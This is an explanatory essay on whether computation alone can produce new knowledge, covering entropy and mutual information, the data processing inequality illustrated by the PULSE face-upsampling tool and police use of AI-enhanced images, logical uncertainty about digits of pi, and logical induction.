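# Can computation alone create new knowledge, without new data from outside?

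## What the question asks

Computation, in the broad sense used here, derives results by rule from information a person or machine already has. Long division, a chess program and a mathematician's proof are all examples. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such results can count as new knowledge when no new observations were added. The question has also become practical, because some language models now learn from text they wrote themselves.

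Information theory, the mathematical study of how to measure, store and transmit information, seems to imply that computation alone cannot create new knowledge. A deterministic procedure cannot meaningfully increase the information in an object under either of the two standard measures, Shannon entropy (defined below) and Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string, however long that program runs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this result with two examples. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms without gathering data from the world, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength starting from little more than the rules.

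### A number and its factors

A small example contains most of the difficulty. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a high-school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave him five minutes to factor the number 8,051. He was sure he could try every possible divisor up to the square root, which is about 90, in the time allowed. But he suspected that the examiners had a trick in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick is to notice that 8,051 is just short of a square:

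$$8051 = 8100 - 49 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

The number has exactly one factorisation into primes, and that did not change during those five minutes. Pomerance had read the number and knew how to divide, so he had everything the answer depends on. He still did not know the answer, but anyone who follows the line of algebra above does, so the puzzle is what the algebra adds.

### Entropy and mutual information

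Claude Shannon's measure of information, from the 1940s, starts from uncertainty about which of several outcomes occurred. A random variable $X$ is a quantity that takes its values with certain probabilities, such as the result of a coin toss. Its Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

For a fair coin, both outcomes have probability ½, so the sum is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because someone who guesses "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

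Mutual information measures how much one random variable reveals, on average, about another. It is the entropy of $X$ minus whatever entropy remains once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin after it is tossed and reports the result. If the friend is always accurate, the report carries 1 bit of information about the toss. If the friend gets one toss in ten wrong at random, it carries about 0.53 bits. A report about some other coin carries no information about this one.

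Suppose an examiner picks one of 1,024 pairs of primes, all equally likely, and prints only the product. Before the exam, a candidate has ten bits of uncertainty about the pair $F$. Each product $N$ comes from only one pair, so $H(F \mid N) = 0$ and $I(F;N) = 10$ bits. By Shannon's measure, the candidate gains all ten bits by reading the number and none from the arithmetic that follows. The number 8,051, taken as fixed rather than drawn at random, contains no information in this sense because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, information in Shannon's theory comes only from random variables.

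Neither formula has a term for time or effort. Both describe the uncertainty of someone who immediately sees every consequence of what they know. To such a person, "8,051" and "83 × 97" are two ways of writing the same number. A bounded reasoner, meaning a person or machine with limited time and memory, can be unsure of the factors even when the entropy is zero. This is called logical uncertainty.

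### Logical and contingent facts

A logical fact follows from definitions, axioms or rules, as does the fact that 83 divides 8,051. A contingent fact, such as today's temperature in Oslo, could have been otherwise and does not follow from rules alone.

Many ordinary questions have both a contingent part and a logical part. Which number the examiners chose in 1960 is contingent, but its factors are a matter of logic. A weather forecast for Oslo follows logically from the forecasting program and the readings it was given, but those readings and tomorrow's actual weather are contingent. It helps to separate the two parts before asking what computation can contribute, because the case for computation is much stronger for the logical part.

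*Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) lays out older philosophical terms for nearby distinctions. A judgment is a priori if its truth does not depend on experience, and a posteriori if it does. It is analytic if it is true by the meanings of its words and so extends nobody's knowledge ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic if it extends knowledge. Everyone in the dispute agrees that judgments about the factors of 8,051 are a priori. Immanuel Kant held that some mathematical judgments are both a priori and synthetic. The logical empiricists of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active between the world wars, denied that any a priori judgment could be synthetic.

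### Rearrangement or discovery

The Vienna Circle's view is that computation only rearranges what somebody put in. Carl Hempel, quoted by D'Agostino, gave the example of deducing "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle". The conclusion repeats part of the premise, and Hempel thought that every mathematical proof does the same on a larger scale, never going "by one iota" beyond its axioms. On this view, Pythagoras's theorem may be psychologically new to a student, but it is not objectively new.

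Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap later made the idea precise. They identified the information in a sentence with the possible states of the world that it excludes. For example, if we consider only whether it will rain tomorrow and whether it will be windy, there are four possible states. "It will rain or be windy" excludes the dry, calm state, and "It will not rain" excludes both rainy states. Only the dry, windy state is left, so it will be windy. That conclusion excludes the two calm states, which the premises had already excluded. In every valid deduction, the premises already exclude every state that the conclusion excludes. This is a large part of the view's appeal, because it explains why a proof can never lead from truths to a falsehood and why no experiment can overturn a proof.

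A version for machine learning appears in Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They consider a language model that writes its own training data and then trains on them, round after round. Let $P_t$ be the model's parameters at round $t$, and let $X$ be the capability it is meant to acquire, with both treated as random variables. If neither the writing nor the training draws on any signal about $X$ beyond $P_t$, then

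$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X),$$

so the loop can keep or lose information about $X$ but never gain any. The result follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data never increases what they reveal about their source.

Opponents reply that reasoning discovers truths. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated the problem with the first view as a dilemma. If the conclusion is not contained in the premises, the inference is invalid, and if it is contained in them, nobody learns anything from the inference, so no inference could be both valid and useful. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He objected to Hempel's word "psychologically" because he thought it reduced the work of logicians and mathematicians to a kind of therapy for mental blocks.

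D'Agostino adds an argument from the amount of computation deduction can require. Each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of states to inspect, so sixty questions leave more than a billion billion. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that no method can always decide in feasible time whether a conclusion follows, even in this simplest kind of logic. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", provably no method can decide every case, even with unlimited time. In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, Floridi and D'Agostino (2009) use both points to argue against the idea that a conclusion's information is already in the premises. If information is whatever reduces uncertainty, and any real reasoner must be uncertain about some of what follows from the premises, then deduction sometimes provides information.

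This argument seems right against Hempel, at least on psychology. Factoring is hard for machines too. According to Pomerance, factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible in 1970, and by 1996 a new algorithm had factored a 130-digit one. Mental blocks do not explain this history. However, the argument does not refute Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theorem, because a valid conclusion still rules out no state that the premises allowed.

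The two views are compatible. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) accept the information-theoretic limit as an upper bound, but argue that it leaves open how much a reasoner with finite resources can extract. One of their examples amounts to a row of eight closed drawers, one of which holds a ball. The contents of the whole row determine the ball's position, which is 3 bits of information. Someone who has time to open only four drawers learns 2 bits on average, and someone who opens more learns more, though the contents never change. They similarly describe factoring a large integer as work that takes a lot of computation and reveals consequences already implicit in a fixed input.

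### Three senses of "new"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "new". The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two of its meanings. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, though Shakespeare had it four centuries earlier. An idea can also be new to humanity, meaning that nobody has had it before, as far as anyone knows. Any idea that is new to humanity is also new to the person or machine that comes up with it, but the reverse is often false.

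Arguments about computation need a further sense of "new", in which a result is new only if what the system already held did not determine it. The factors of 8,051 are not new in this sense to anyone who has the number and knows the rules of arithmetic. Neither are the factors of $2^{251}-1$, though they took centuries to find. According to Pomerance, Marin Mersenne guessed that the number was composite some 300 years before 1984, and a proof followed about a century before 1984. Nobody completed the factorisation until February 1984, when a Cray computer at Sandia did it in 32 hours.

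| Result | New to the system | New to humanity | Undetermined by what the system held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of 8,051, for a contestant in 1960 | yes | no | no |
| Complete factorisation of $2^{251}-1$, in 1984 | yes | yes | no |
| Today's temperature in Oslo, for someone who looks it up | yes | no | yes |
| A measurement that nobody has taken before | yes | yes | yes |

People who say that computation creates nothing new usually mean "new" in the last column's sense. Hempel did, and so do Wang and colleagues when they conclude that a closed loop produces no new information. A mathematician who announces a new theorem means that humanity did not have it before. Researchers who study learning mostly care about what is new to the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), for example, defines learnable information relative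 to an observer with limited capacity and computing time, so the same data can hold more of it for one model than for another. Separating these senses mostly resolves Cohen and Nagel's dilemma, since a conclusion can be "contained" in its premises in the last column's sense and still be new in the first column's.

The choice of sense also affects how much a theorem rules out. If $X$ in the inequality above is the temperature in Oslo, a sealed-off model cannot learn any more about it, which is a serious limit. If $X$ is the factorisation of 8,051, its entropy is zero, so both sides of the inequality are zero and the inequality does not limit how good the model can become at factoring.

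### What counts as external data

External data are observations whose outcome is not determined by the programs and data a system already has. One way to test an observation is to imagine a copy of the system with unlimited time and memory but no contact with the world. If the copy could work out what the observation would show, the observation is not external data for that system. A thermometer reading from Oslo is external data. If a friend calls to say that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the factors are not external data, although the call saves the listener some arithmetic.

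Other authors define outside data differently. Zenil and colleagues stress that external information need not be human text, and their examples include sensor readings, failed experiments and theorem checkers. They also note that a large body of real data may correct a model very little if the model already represents what is in it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, uses "external data" more loosely, describing a model that generates its own training examples as no longer dependent on it.

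Some inputs, such as the rules of a game, are hard to classify as either part of the computation or data from outside. Finzi and colleagues describe AlphaZero as taking in no human data, and once a programmer has typed in the rules of chess, the program can use them to determine who has won any finished game. But people chose those rules, and Zenil and colleagues treat them as a stable structure outside the player that keeps its training from being a closed loop.

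It is similarly unclear whether a proof checker, a program that checks that every step of a proof is valid, counts as an outside source. Whether a particular proof is valid is a logical fact, so the sealed copy could in principle have worked it out unaided. But the checker's verdict does not depend on how confident the prover was, and Wang and colleagues count ground-truth verification as a signal from outside the loop.

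With random numbers the trouble runs the other way. Nothing a system holds settles how a physical coin will land, so by the letter of the definition the toss is external data, yet it reveals nothing about Oslo, or chess, or anything except the coin. Wang and colleagues do not count such noise as a signal. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) offers a more generous description, on which information is generated whenever one message can diverge into several. (Numbers from a random-number program are a different matter, since the program and its starting value settle them.)

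For language models, the most important case is the human text on which developers first trained them. The people who wrote it had read thermometers, run experiments and recorded what happened, and traces of all that remain in the trained model. Whether the text counts as external data depends on when we start counting. It is an enormous amount of external data if we start before training, but if we start afterwards, the model already holds whatever it retained from the text, and anything it then derives from that counts as computation.

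## What the data processing inequality rules out: a blurred photograph

PULSE, a program from Duke University, turns a 16-by-16-pixel picture of a face into a sharp 1,024-by-1,024 portrait. At the usual 24 bits per colour pixel, the input is 6,144 bits and the output is about 25.2 million. What the person looked like is a contingent fact, so the data processing inequality applies, and no calculation from the small picture alone can yield more information about the face than that picture contains. Most of the 25.2 million bits must therefore come from somewhere else.

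### How PULSE draws a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that generates a new face instead of sharpening the small picture. It uses StyleGAN, a program by NVIDIA researchers that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic portrait of a person who does not exist. The method starts with a random list, runs StyleGAN on it, shrinks the resulting face to 16 by 16 pixels and measures how far it is from the input. It then adjusts the numbers to bring the two closer. After 100 such steps, which take about five seconds, it returns an invented face that, when shrunk, very nearly matches the input's 256 pixels.

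Many pictures pass that test. If we allow every combination of pixels, each small picture has on average $2^{25{,}165{,}824-6{,}144} = 2^{25{,}159{,}680}$ large ones that shrink to it. Nearly all of these are visual noise, so the program needs StyleGAN to restrict it to plausible faces. Many plausible faces still remain, and Menon and colleagues show visibly different people who all shrink to the same input.

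Designers trained earlier programs to keep the error per pixel small. The best answer by that standard is the average of all the faces that fit the input, which looks blurred. The blur accurately reflects what the input leaves open. PULSE instead produces one face that fits, and the result looks much better. Forty people rated portraits of 128 by 128 pixels on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave PULSE 3.60 on average, compared with 2.92 for the best earlier program and 3.74 for real photographs.

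On a standard measure of pixel-by-pixel agreement with the original, where higher is better, PULSE scored 22.0. Simple interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels and uses no knowledge of faces, scored 23.4. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design PULSE to do well on this measure. Still, the two sets of scores show that a picture can become more convincing and less accurate at the same time. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) establishes a trade-off of this kind for image restoration by generative models, in which high visual quality brings more hallucination, meaning invented detail.

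### The Obama picture

In June 2020 people began trying PULSE on famous faces. It turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a white man and made Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white too, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020). People argued about the cause, and the program's creators thought it had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training photographs. Their paper cites a count in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black.

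Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, blamed PULSE's search. Using the same StyleGAN model but different random starting points, he got more non-white faces from the same pixelated photo of Obama. Menon and colleagues had tested that explanation too, and report that extra random starts did not seem to help. They also checked whether PULSE failed more often for some groups. It found a fitting face for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white ones and 90.2% of Latino ones, and they concluded that these differences were not the main cause. In the wider argument that followed, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that systems are biased when their data are biased. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, called the failure to test for the problem negligent, and objected to LeCun's suggestion that researchers need to worry about it less than engineers do.

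Both sides of this dispute accept that many different faces reduce to the same pattern of pixels. Klingemann told The Verge that there are probably millions. The pattern did not determine which of them PULSE would return, so the generator, the search or both must have.

An image of only 256 pixels can still be enough to identify someone. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* described the small picture as "pixelated yet recognizable", and many people did recognise it. Picking one person out of eight billion takes only about 33 bits, and a viewer who already knows Obama's face can compare it with the pixels. The documentation published with PULSE correctly states that the program "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image", but it goes too far in claiming that PULSE demonstrates that face recognition from blurry images is impossible. Many faces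 fit the same pixels, so no one can recover a stranger's features from them, but a viewer can still match them to a familiar face.

Police have since treated invented detail as evidence. After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released grainy pictures of a person of interest, and a sheriff's office in Utah posted a "much clearer image". DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the clearer image was AI-generated. It showed a wristwatch that the original lacked, a meaningless symbol on the cap and a bystander who was not there. After the arrest, people noticed that the ears and mouth in the suspect's police photograph differed from those in the invented face, and claimed that the FBI had caught the wrong man. A year later, a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered picture from a burglary case and ended the practice (Public Radio East, *Martin County Sheriff's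 Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, 2026).

A case in Leesburg, Virginia, went better because the police also had witness statements. FOX 5's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect* describes how they used ChatGPT to produce a clearer picture of a robber's sweatshirt. They knew from the grainy image and the statements together that it was a Ravens sweatshirt with a "five" on it. They had no such information about the face, and cropped it out. The statements were external data, so they could legitimately add to what the camera had caught.

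### The inequality and its proof

Let $X$ be the original face, $Y$ the small picture and $Z$ the restored portrait, all treated as random variables. The theorem needs one condition, which mathematicians call the Markov condition: once $Y$ is fixed, $Z$ has no further connection with $X$. In symbols,

$$p(x,y,z) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid y).$$

Under that condition,

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof counts what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$ in two ways. Someone could look at $Y$ first and then at $Z$, or the other way round, and the total has to be the same. This is the chain rule for mutual information:

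$$I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The term $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is the number of bits that $Z$ adds, on average, for someone who already has $Y$. By the Markov condition it is zero. The term $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ cannot be negative, because on average further information never makes anyone less certain. So

$$I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z) \ge I(X;Z).$$

The leftover term, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the relevant information lost in processing, and it is zero when none is lost. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that renaming outcomes one for one preserves the information, while merging or dropping outcomes can only reduce it. Software can therefore sometimes sharpen a photograph legitimately. If a known blur turns every sharp picture into a different blurred one, and there is little noise, a calculation can reverse the blur.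 But shrinking a portrait to 16 by 16 pixels turns an enormous number of different portraits into the same image, so no calculation can tell from that image which portrait was the original.

For a numerical example, take the friend from earlier who misreports one coin toss in ten and so conveys $1 - h(0.1) = 0.531$ bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Now suppose the friend tells a second person, who did not see the toss and also garbles one report in ten. The final report is correct if both people get it right or if their errors cancel, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. It conveys

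$$1 - h(0.18) = 0.320 \text{ bits}.$$

The second person could do better by repeating the report faithfully, but could never convey more than 0.531 bits about the toss. Writing the report out a million times would fill a million bits of storage and still convey only 0.531 bits about the toss. If the second person had also watched the coin, with independent errors at the same rate, the two reports together would convey 0.742 bits. Similarly, a second frame from a security camera can improve a portrait because it is another measurement of the face.

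With real software, the Markov condition needs checking. PULSE uses StyleGAN and some random numbers as well as the small picture. The random numbers have nothing to do with Obama. But StyleGAN was trained on photographs, and if they included pictures of the person shown, the output could contain true details that the small picture lacks. The inequality would then still hold, but $Y$ would be the small picture and the trained software together.

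If all the photographs were of other people, they provide knowledge about faces in general, such as where eyes sit and how skin looks. That knowledge makes PULSE's guesses far better than random pixels. But mutual information is defined for an ideal observer who already knows how faces vary, so the photographs give that observer no further information about this face. The detail PULSE filled in therefore came from other people's faces and from chance. The white man it drew may well have had a face no one had seen before, but his features were not evidence about Obama's.

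### The version for single objects

Grünwald and Vitányi recount that Andrei Kolmogorov thought Shannon's reliance on a random source was reasonable for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but was unsure how to apply it to a novel. They illustrate the problem with a source that sends one of only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, however long and complicated the messages are. Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, measures the information in an individual string $x$.

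It obeys a similar rule. If $f$ is any computable procedure, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$ and $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on $x$ or $f$. The proof is short. Take the shortest program that prints $x$, attach the shortest program for $f$, and add a few instructions to feed one into the other. The result prints $f(x)$, so the shortest program that does so cannot be longer.

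This bound concerns how complicated the output is. To ask what the output reveals about some other object $y$, we need mutual information between single strings:

$$I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y),$$

the number of bits saved by describing the two together. Leonid Levin showed that processing cannot increase this quantity either, except by a constant that depends on the procedure. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper first published in 1984, puts it this way: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Grünwald and Vitányi give a form that makes the constant explicit:

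$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + c.$$

The term $K(f)$ has the same role as the Markov condition. A program that stored Obama's portrait could print it whatever picture it received, but the program would have to be long enough to hold the portrait. The inequality allows for this by including $K(f)$ on the right-hand side. StyleGAN makes PULSE a long program, so the bound by itself permits a large gain, and we have to examine what the program contains.

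Adding random numbers does not get around the limit. A random process can guess right by luck, but the probability of gaining $d$ bits about $y$ is at most a constant times $2^{-d}$. For 20 bits, that is about one in a million times the constant. Levin stated the inequalities for infinite sequences in 1974 without proofs. Vereshchagin (2019) gave the first published proof of the randomised case in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a recent variant under the name "No information ex nihilo".

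### Why this does not limit mathematics

The data processing inequality seriously restricts what computation can reveal about faces, coins and crimes, but it does not show that a machine working from axioms can never discover anything in mathematics. For any logical fact, such as the factors of 8,051, the inequality reduces to $0 \le 0$, which holds whether the machine proves a great theorem or prints nonsense.

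Treating the fact as randomly chosen does not help much. In the example of the examiner and the 1,024 pairs of primes, a candidate who writes down the factors and one who copies out the question both give 10 bits of information about the pair, so the inequality holds with equality for both.

A defender of Hempel's view can reply that this is a loophole in Shannon's definitions, and that Kolmogorov's version closes it. Single objects, such as the number 8,051 or a list of theorems, have a Kolmogorov complexity. A program could go through every string of up to a million symbols, test whether it is a valid proof from some fixed axioms, and print the last line of each one that passes. The program needs the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which might come to a few pages of code. Its output would include every theorem whose proof, written out in full, fits within the limit.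 So the whole list has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few pages, hardly more than the axioms.

This reply is correct as far as it goes, and Levin took the idea further. He considered the set of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than $10^{10}$ symbols, which no short program can generate even in unlimited time. He postulated that the library of all mathematical publications contains almost no information about this set, and said this could not be proved. The library is full of true statements of arithmetic, but a short program can list the ones that follow from known axioms, so by this measure they add almost no information. The postulate does limit what the library can contain about truths that do not follow from those axioms.

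For truths that do follow, a short description doesn't indicate how much work it takes to find them. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and the few pages of code above would run for an extremely long time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, and the program would have to test all of them before it got to proofs of 101 symbols. The same is true of a single question, such as whether $2^{251}-1$ is prime. The answer is "no", and a program that prints "no" is a few characters long, whether or not anybody has reason to believe it. The difference in complexity between knowing the answer and not knowing it is easily within the constant $c$.

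Levin acknowledged that most of his paper ignores the speed of computation. He also defined an alternative measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. It is an early relative of the measures researchers now use for observers with limited computing power. By Levin's alternative measure, a theorem can be far more complex than the axioms it follows from if finding its proof takes an enormous search.

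## How reasoning settles what was already implied: an unknown digit of pi

The data processing inequality leaves open what a reasoner gains by working out a logical fact. The quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is a good test case because the definition of pi determines it, but nobody has worked it out yet. The longest calculation so far stopped at 314 trillion digits, less than a third of the way. The data storage website StorageReview and the memory maker Micron ran it on a single server for nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026).

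Everything the digit depends on fits on one line. The record calculation used a formula that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1988:

$$\frac{1}{\pi} = 12 \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^k\,(6k)!\,(545140134k + 13591409)}{(3k)!\,(k!)^3\,640320^{3k+3/2}}.$$

Each further term supplies about 14 more correct digits, so reaching the quadrillionth takes roughly 70 trillion terms.

### Before and after the calculation

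A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Before anyone does the calculation, a sensible person has a credence of 1/10 in each of the ten possible digits. If we put these credences into Shannon's formula, the person's uncertainty is

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{10}\log_2 10 = 3.32 \text{ bits}.$$

Afterwards, the reasoner has credence 1 in one digit and 0 in the other nine. It has gone from 3.32 bits of uncertainty to zero without measuring anything in the world. Those bits measured the reasoner's uncertainty, since the digit itself, like the factors of 8,051, has zero entropy.

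The figure of 1/10 is a judgment and does not follow from any theorem. Mathematicians suspect that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits turns up as often in the long run as it would in a random sequence, but nobody has proved even that the digit 7 appears infinitely often. The evidence comes from digits that computers have already produced, so the starting credence itself rests partly on earlier computation. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, the mathematician Michael Kleber reported in April 2026 that all ten trillion possible 13-digit sequences occur within roughly the first 294.4 trillion places.

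The final credence should be slightly less than 1, because calculations can go wrong. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that in 1853 William Shanks sent the printer a book giving pi to 607 places. Only the first 527 were right, and it took about ninety years for anyone to notice. Record holders now check their work with a second formula, which gives the base-16 digits of pi at any chosen position without computing the ones before it. According to *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a page on Numberworld by the makers of the program used for the 314-trillion-digit run, these digits must match the last ones of the main calculation. The program also has a step that carries any earlier error through to the end, where the check would catch it. The chance of ten such digits matching by luck is about one in a trillion.

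A digit of pi read off a screen is not external data, because a sealed copy of the system with unlimited time could work out what the screen would show. The user's evidence for the digit does seem to depend on observing the world, as the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out about a computer that tests whether numbers are prime. People who believe the computer's answer rely on their knowledge of physics and of how the machine works, so their evidence is not purely a priori.

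### From Mill to virtual information

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked whether deduction can ever prove anything. He considered the syllogism, an argument with two premises, such as "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal." Mill argued that nobody is entitled to say that all men are mortal while still in doubt about Socrates, so the argument, as a proof, assumes its own conclusion. He still thought deduction was useful. In his view, the real inference happens earlier, when people go from the deaths they have seen to expecting that others will die too. The general statement records that inference, and deduction is the skill of reading the record correctly.

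Mill's complaint is strongest against generalisations that people reached by looking at cases. The Chudnovskys established their formula by proof, not by checking its digits one at a time, so they were entitled to believe it while knowing nothing about the quadrillionth digit. Using the formula to find that digit is therefore not circular.

In the same year, Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was right that people supplied the method, as they did for the pi record, but people can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. Lovelace's own main example was a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions whose later members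 mathematicians have to compute because they cannot read them off.

Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He blamed the contrary view on an assumption to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Turing expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act on his part and was no credit to the machine. He responded that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. His argument shows that a machine's output can tell people something they did not know, even when they wrote the program, but it does not show that the machine was original, which Lovelace had denied.

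Two years later Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, set out their measure of information by excluded states, which takes for granted the assumption Turing rejected. In bits, the information in a sentence $s$ is

$$\mathrm{INF}(s) = -\log_2 \Pr(s).$$

A logical truth holds in every possible state, so its probability is 1 and its information is zero. A contradiction holds in none, so its information is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this odd result, writing that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true."

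Carnap and Bar-Hillel designed the measure for very simple languages. If we extended it to arithmetic, then of the ten sentences of the form "the quadrillionth digit of pi is $d$", the true one would carry no information and each of the nine false ones would carry an infinite amount. Someone who hasn't done the calculation can't tell which sentence is true, so they can't use the measure to say how much they would learn from it. The values are correct for the ideal receiver Carnap and Bar-Hillel had in mind, who already knows all of logic and mathematics.

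Hintikka called this situation the scandal of deduction and proposed two measures of information. Depth information is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which deduction never increases and which no program can always compute in first-order logic. Surface information is computable, and it grows when a deduction introduces individuals that the premises did not mention, much as a proof in geometry may need a line that is not in the original figure. Hintikka thought such steps were what Kant meant by synthetic a priori reasoning. But Floridi and D'Agostino point out that his proposal covers only some arguments in first-order logic. It treats all reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, however much computation it needs.

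Floridi and D'Agostino's answer uses what they call virtual information, a supposition that is not in the premises but that the reasoner has to make temporarily to reach the conclusion. For example, suppose we know that Anna or Ben has the key, that the door is open if Anna has it, and that the door is open if Ben has it. To conclude that the door is open, we suppose first that Anna has the key and then that Ben does, though neither supposition is in the premises. If we know instead that Anna or Ben has the key and that Anna does not, we can conclude that Ben has it without supposing anything. They count only arguments that need no suppositions as uninformative, and rank the rest by how many suppositions a reasoner has to nest. A computer can handle any fixed depth of nesting in feasible time, but the computation required grows with each level.

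This explains why some short puzzles are hard, but it does not seem to help with pi. An engineer could write the whole calculation as a circuit of simple logical gates. Given the starting values, each gate's output follows from its inputs, with no need to suppose anything. The calculation therefore has a depth of zero, so by this measure it is uninformative, even if it takes months. A digit of pi is hard to find because the calculation has so many steps. Credences do reflect what the steps achieve, but the usual theory of credences does not allow a reasoner to be unsure of the digit at all.

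### Why probability theory assumes the answer is known

Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "the quadrillionth digit of pi is 7". By the laws of probability, if $A$ implies $B$, then $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain with a nearer digit, this forces a reasoner to know the answer already. If $\varphi$ is true, everything implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". So

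$$\Pr(\varphi) \ge \Pr(1+1=2) = 1.$$

If $\varphi$ is false, the same argument gives it a probability of zero. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A person who assigns a credence of 1/10 to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi violates the requirement for all ten values, yet 1/10 is clearly the sensible credence.

The usual defence of the laws of probability appeals to betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Someone who pays 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 3 has made a bet of this kind, unless the digit is 3. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this demands too much, since a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer does not. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made a similar complaint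 in 1967, that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute it first to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Ian Hacking responded in the same year by changing the rules so that an implication constrains a person's credences only once that person has noticed it. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and later used the name "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, a chess program's estimate of the probability that a move wins goes up and down as it looks further ahead, though the position stays the same. In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what consistent probabilities for the sentences of first-order logic would look like for someone who had finished reasoning. Forty years later, he proposed that people with limited resources need to be consistent only within the set of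 sentences they are considering.

These proposals permit silly credences about pi as well as sensible ones. Hacking's rules allow a credence of 0.9 that the digit is 7 until somebody does the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general criticism that relaxing a law until someone has proved an implication does not settle which probabilities are good before the proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

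Their own proposal, logical induction, answers that question with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and has to buy and sell at that price. A price of 75 cents represents a credence of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for instance, it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

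The customers are computer programs called traders. Each day a trader reads the prices so far and places orders. Its computing time can grow each day, but only as a polynomial in the day number $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, which is the usual standard for a feasible calculation. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader spends a few dollars before the theorem appears on the published list, then gains 50 cents a day forever.

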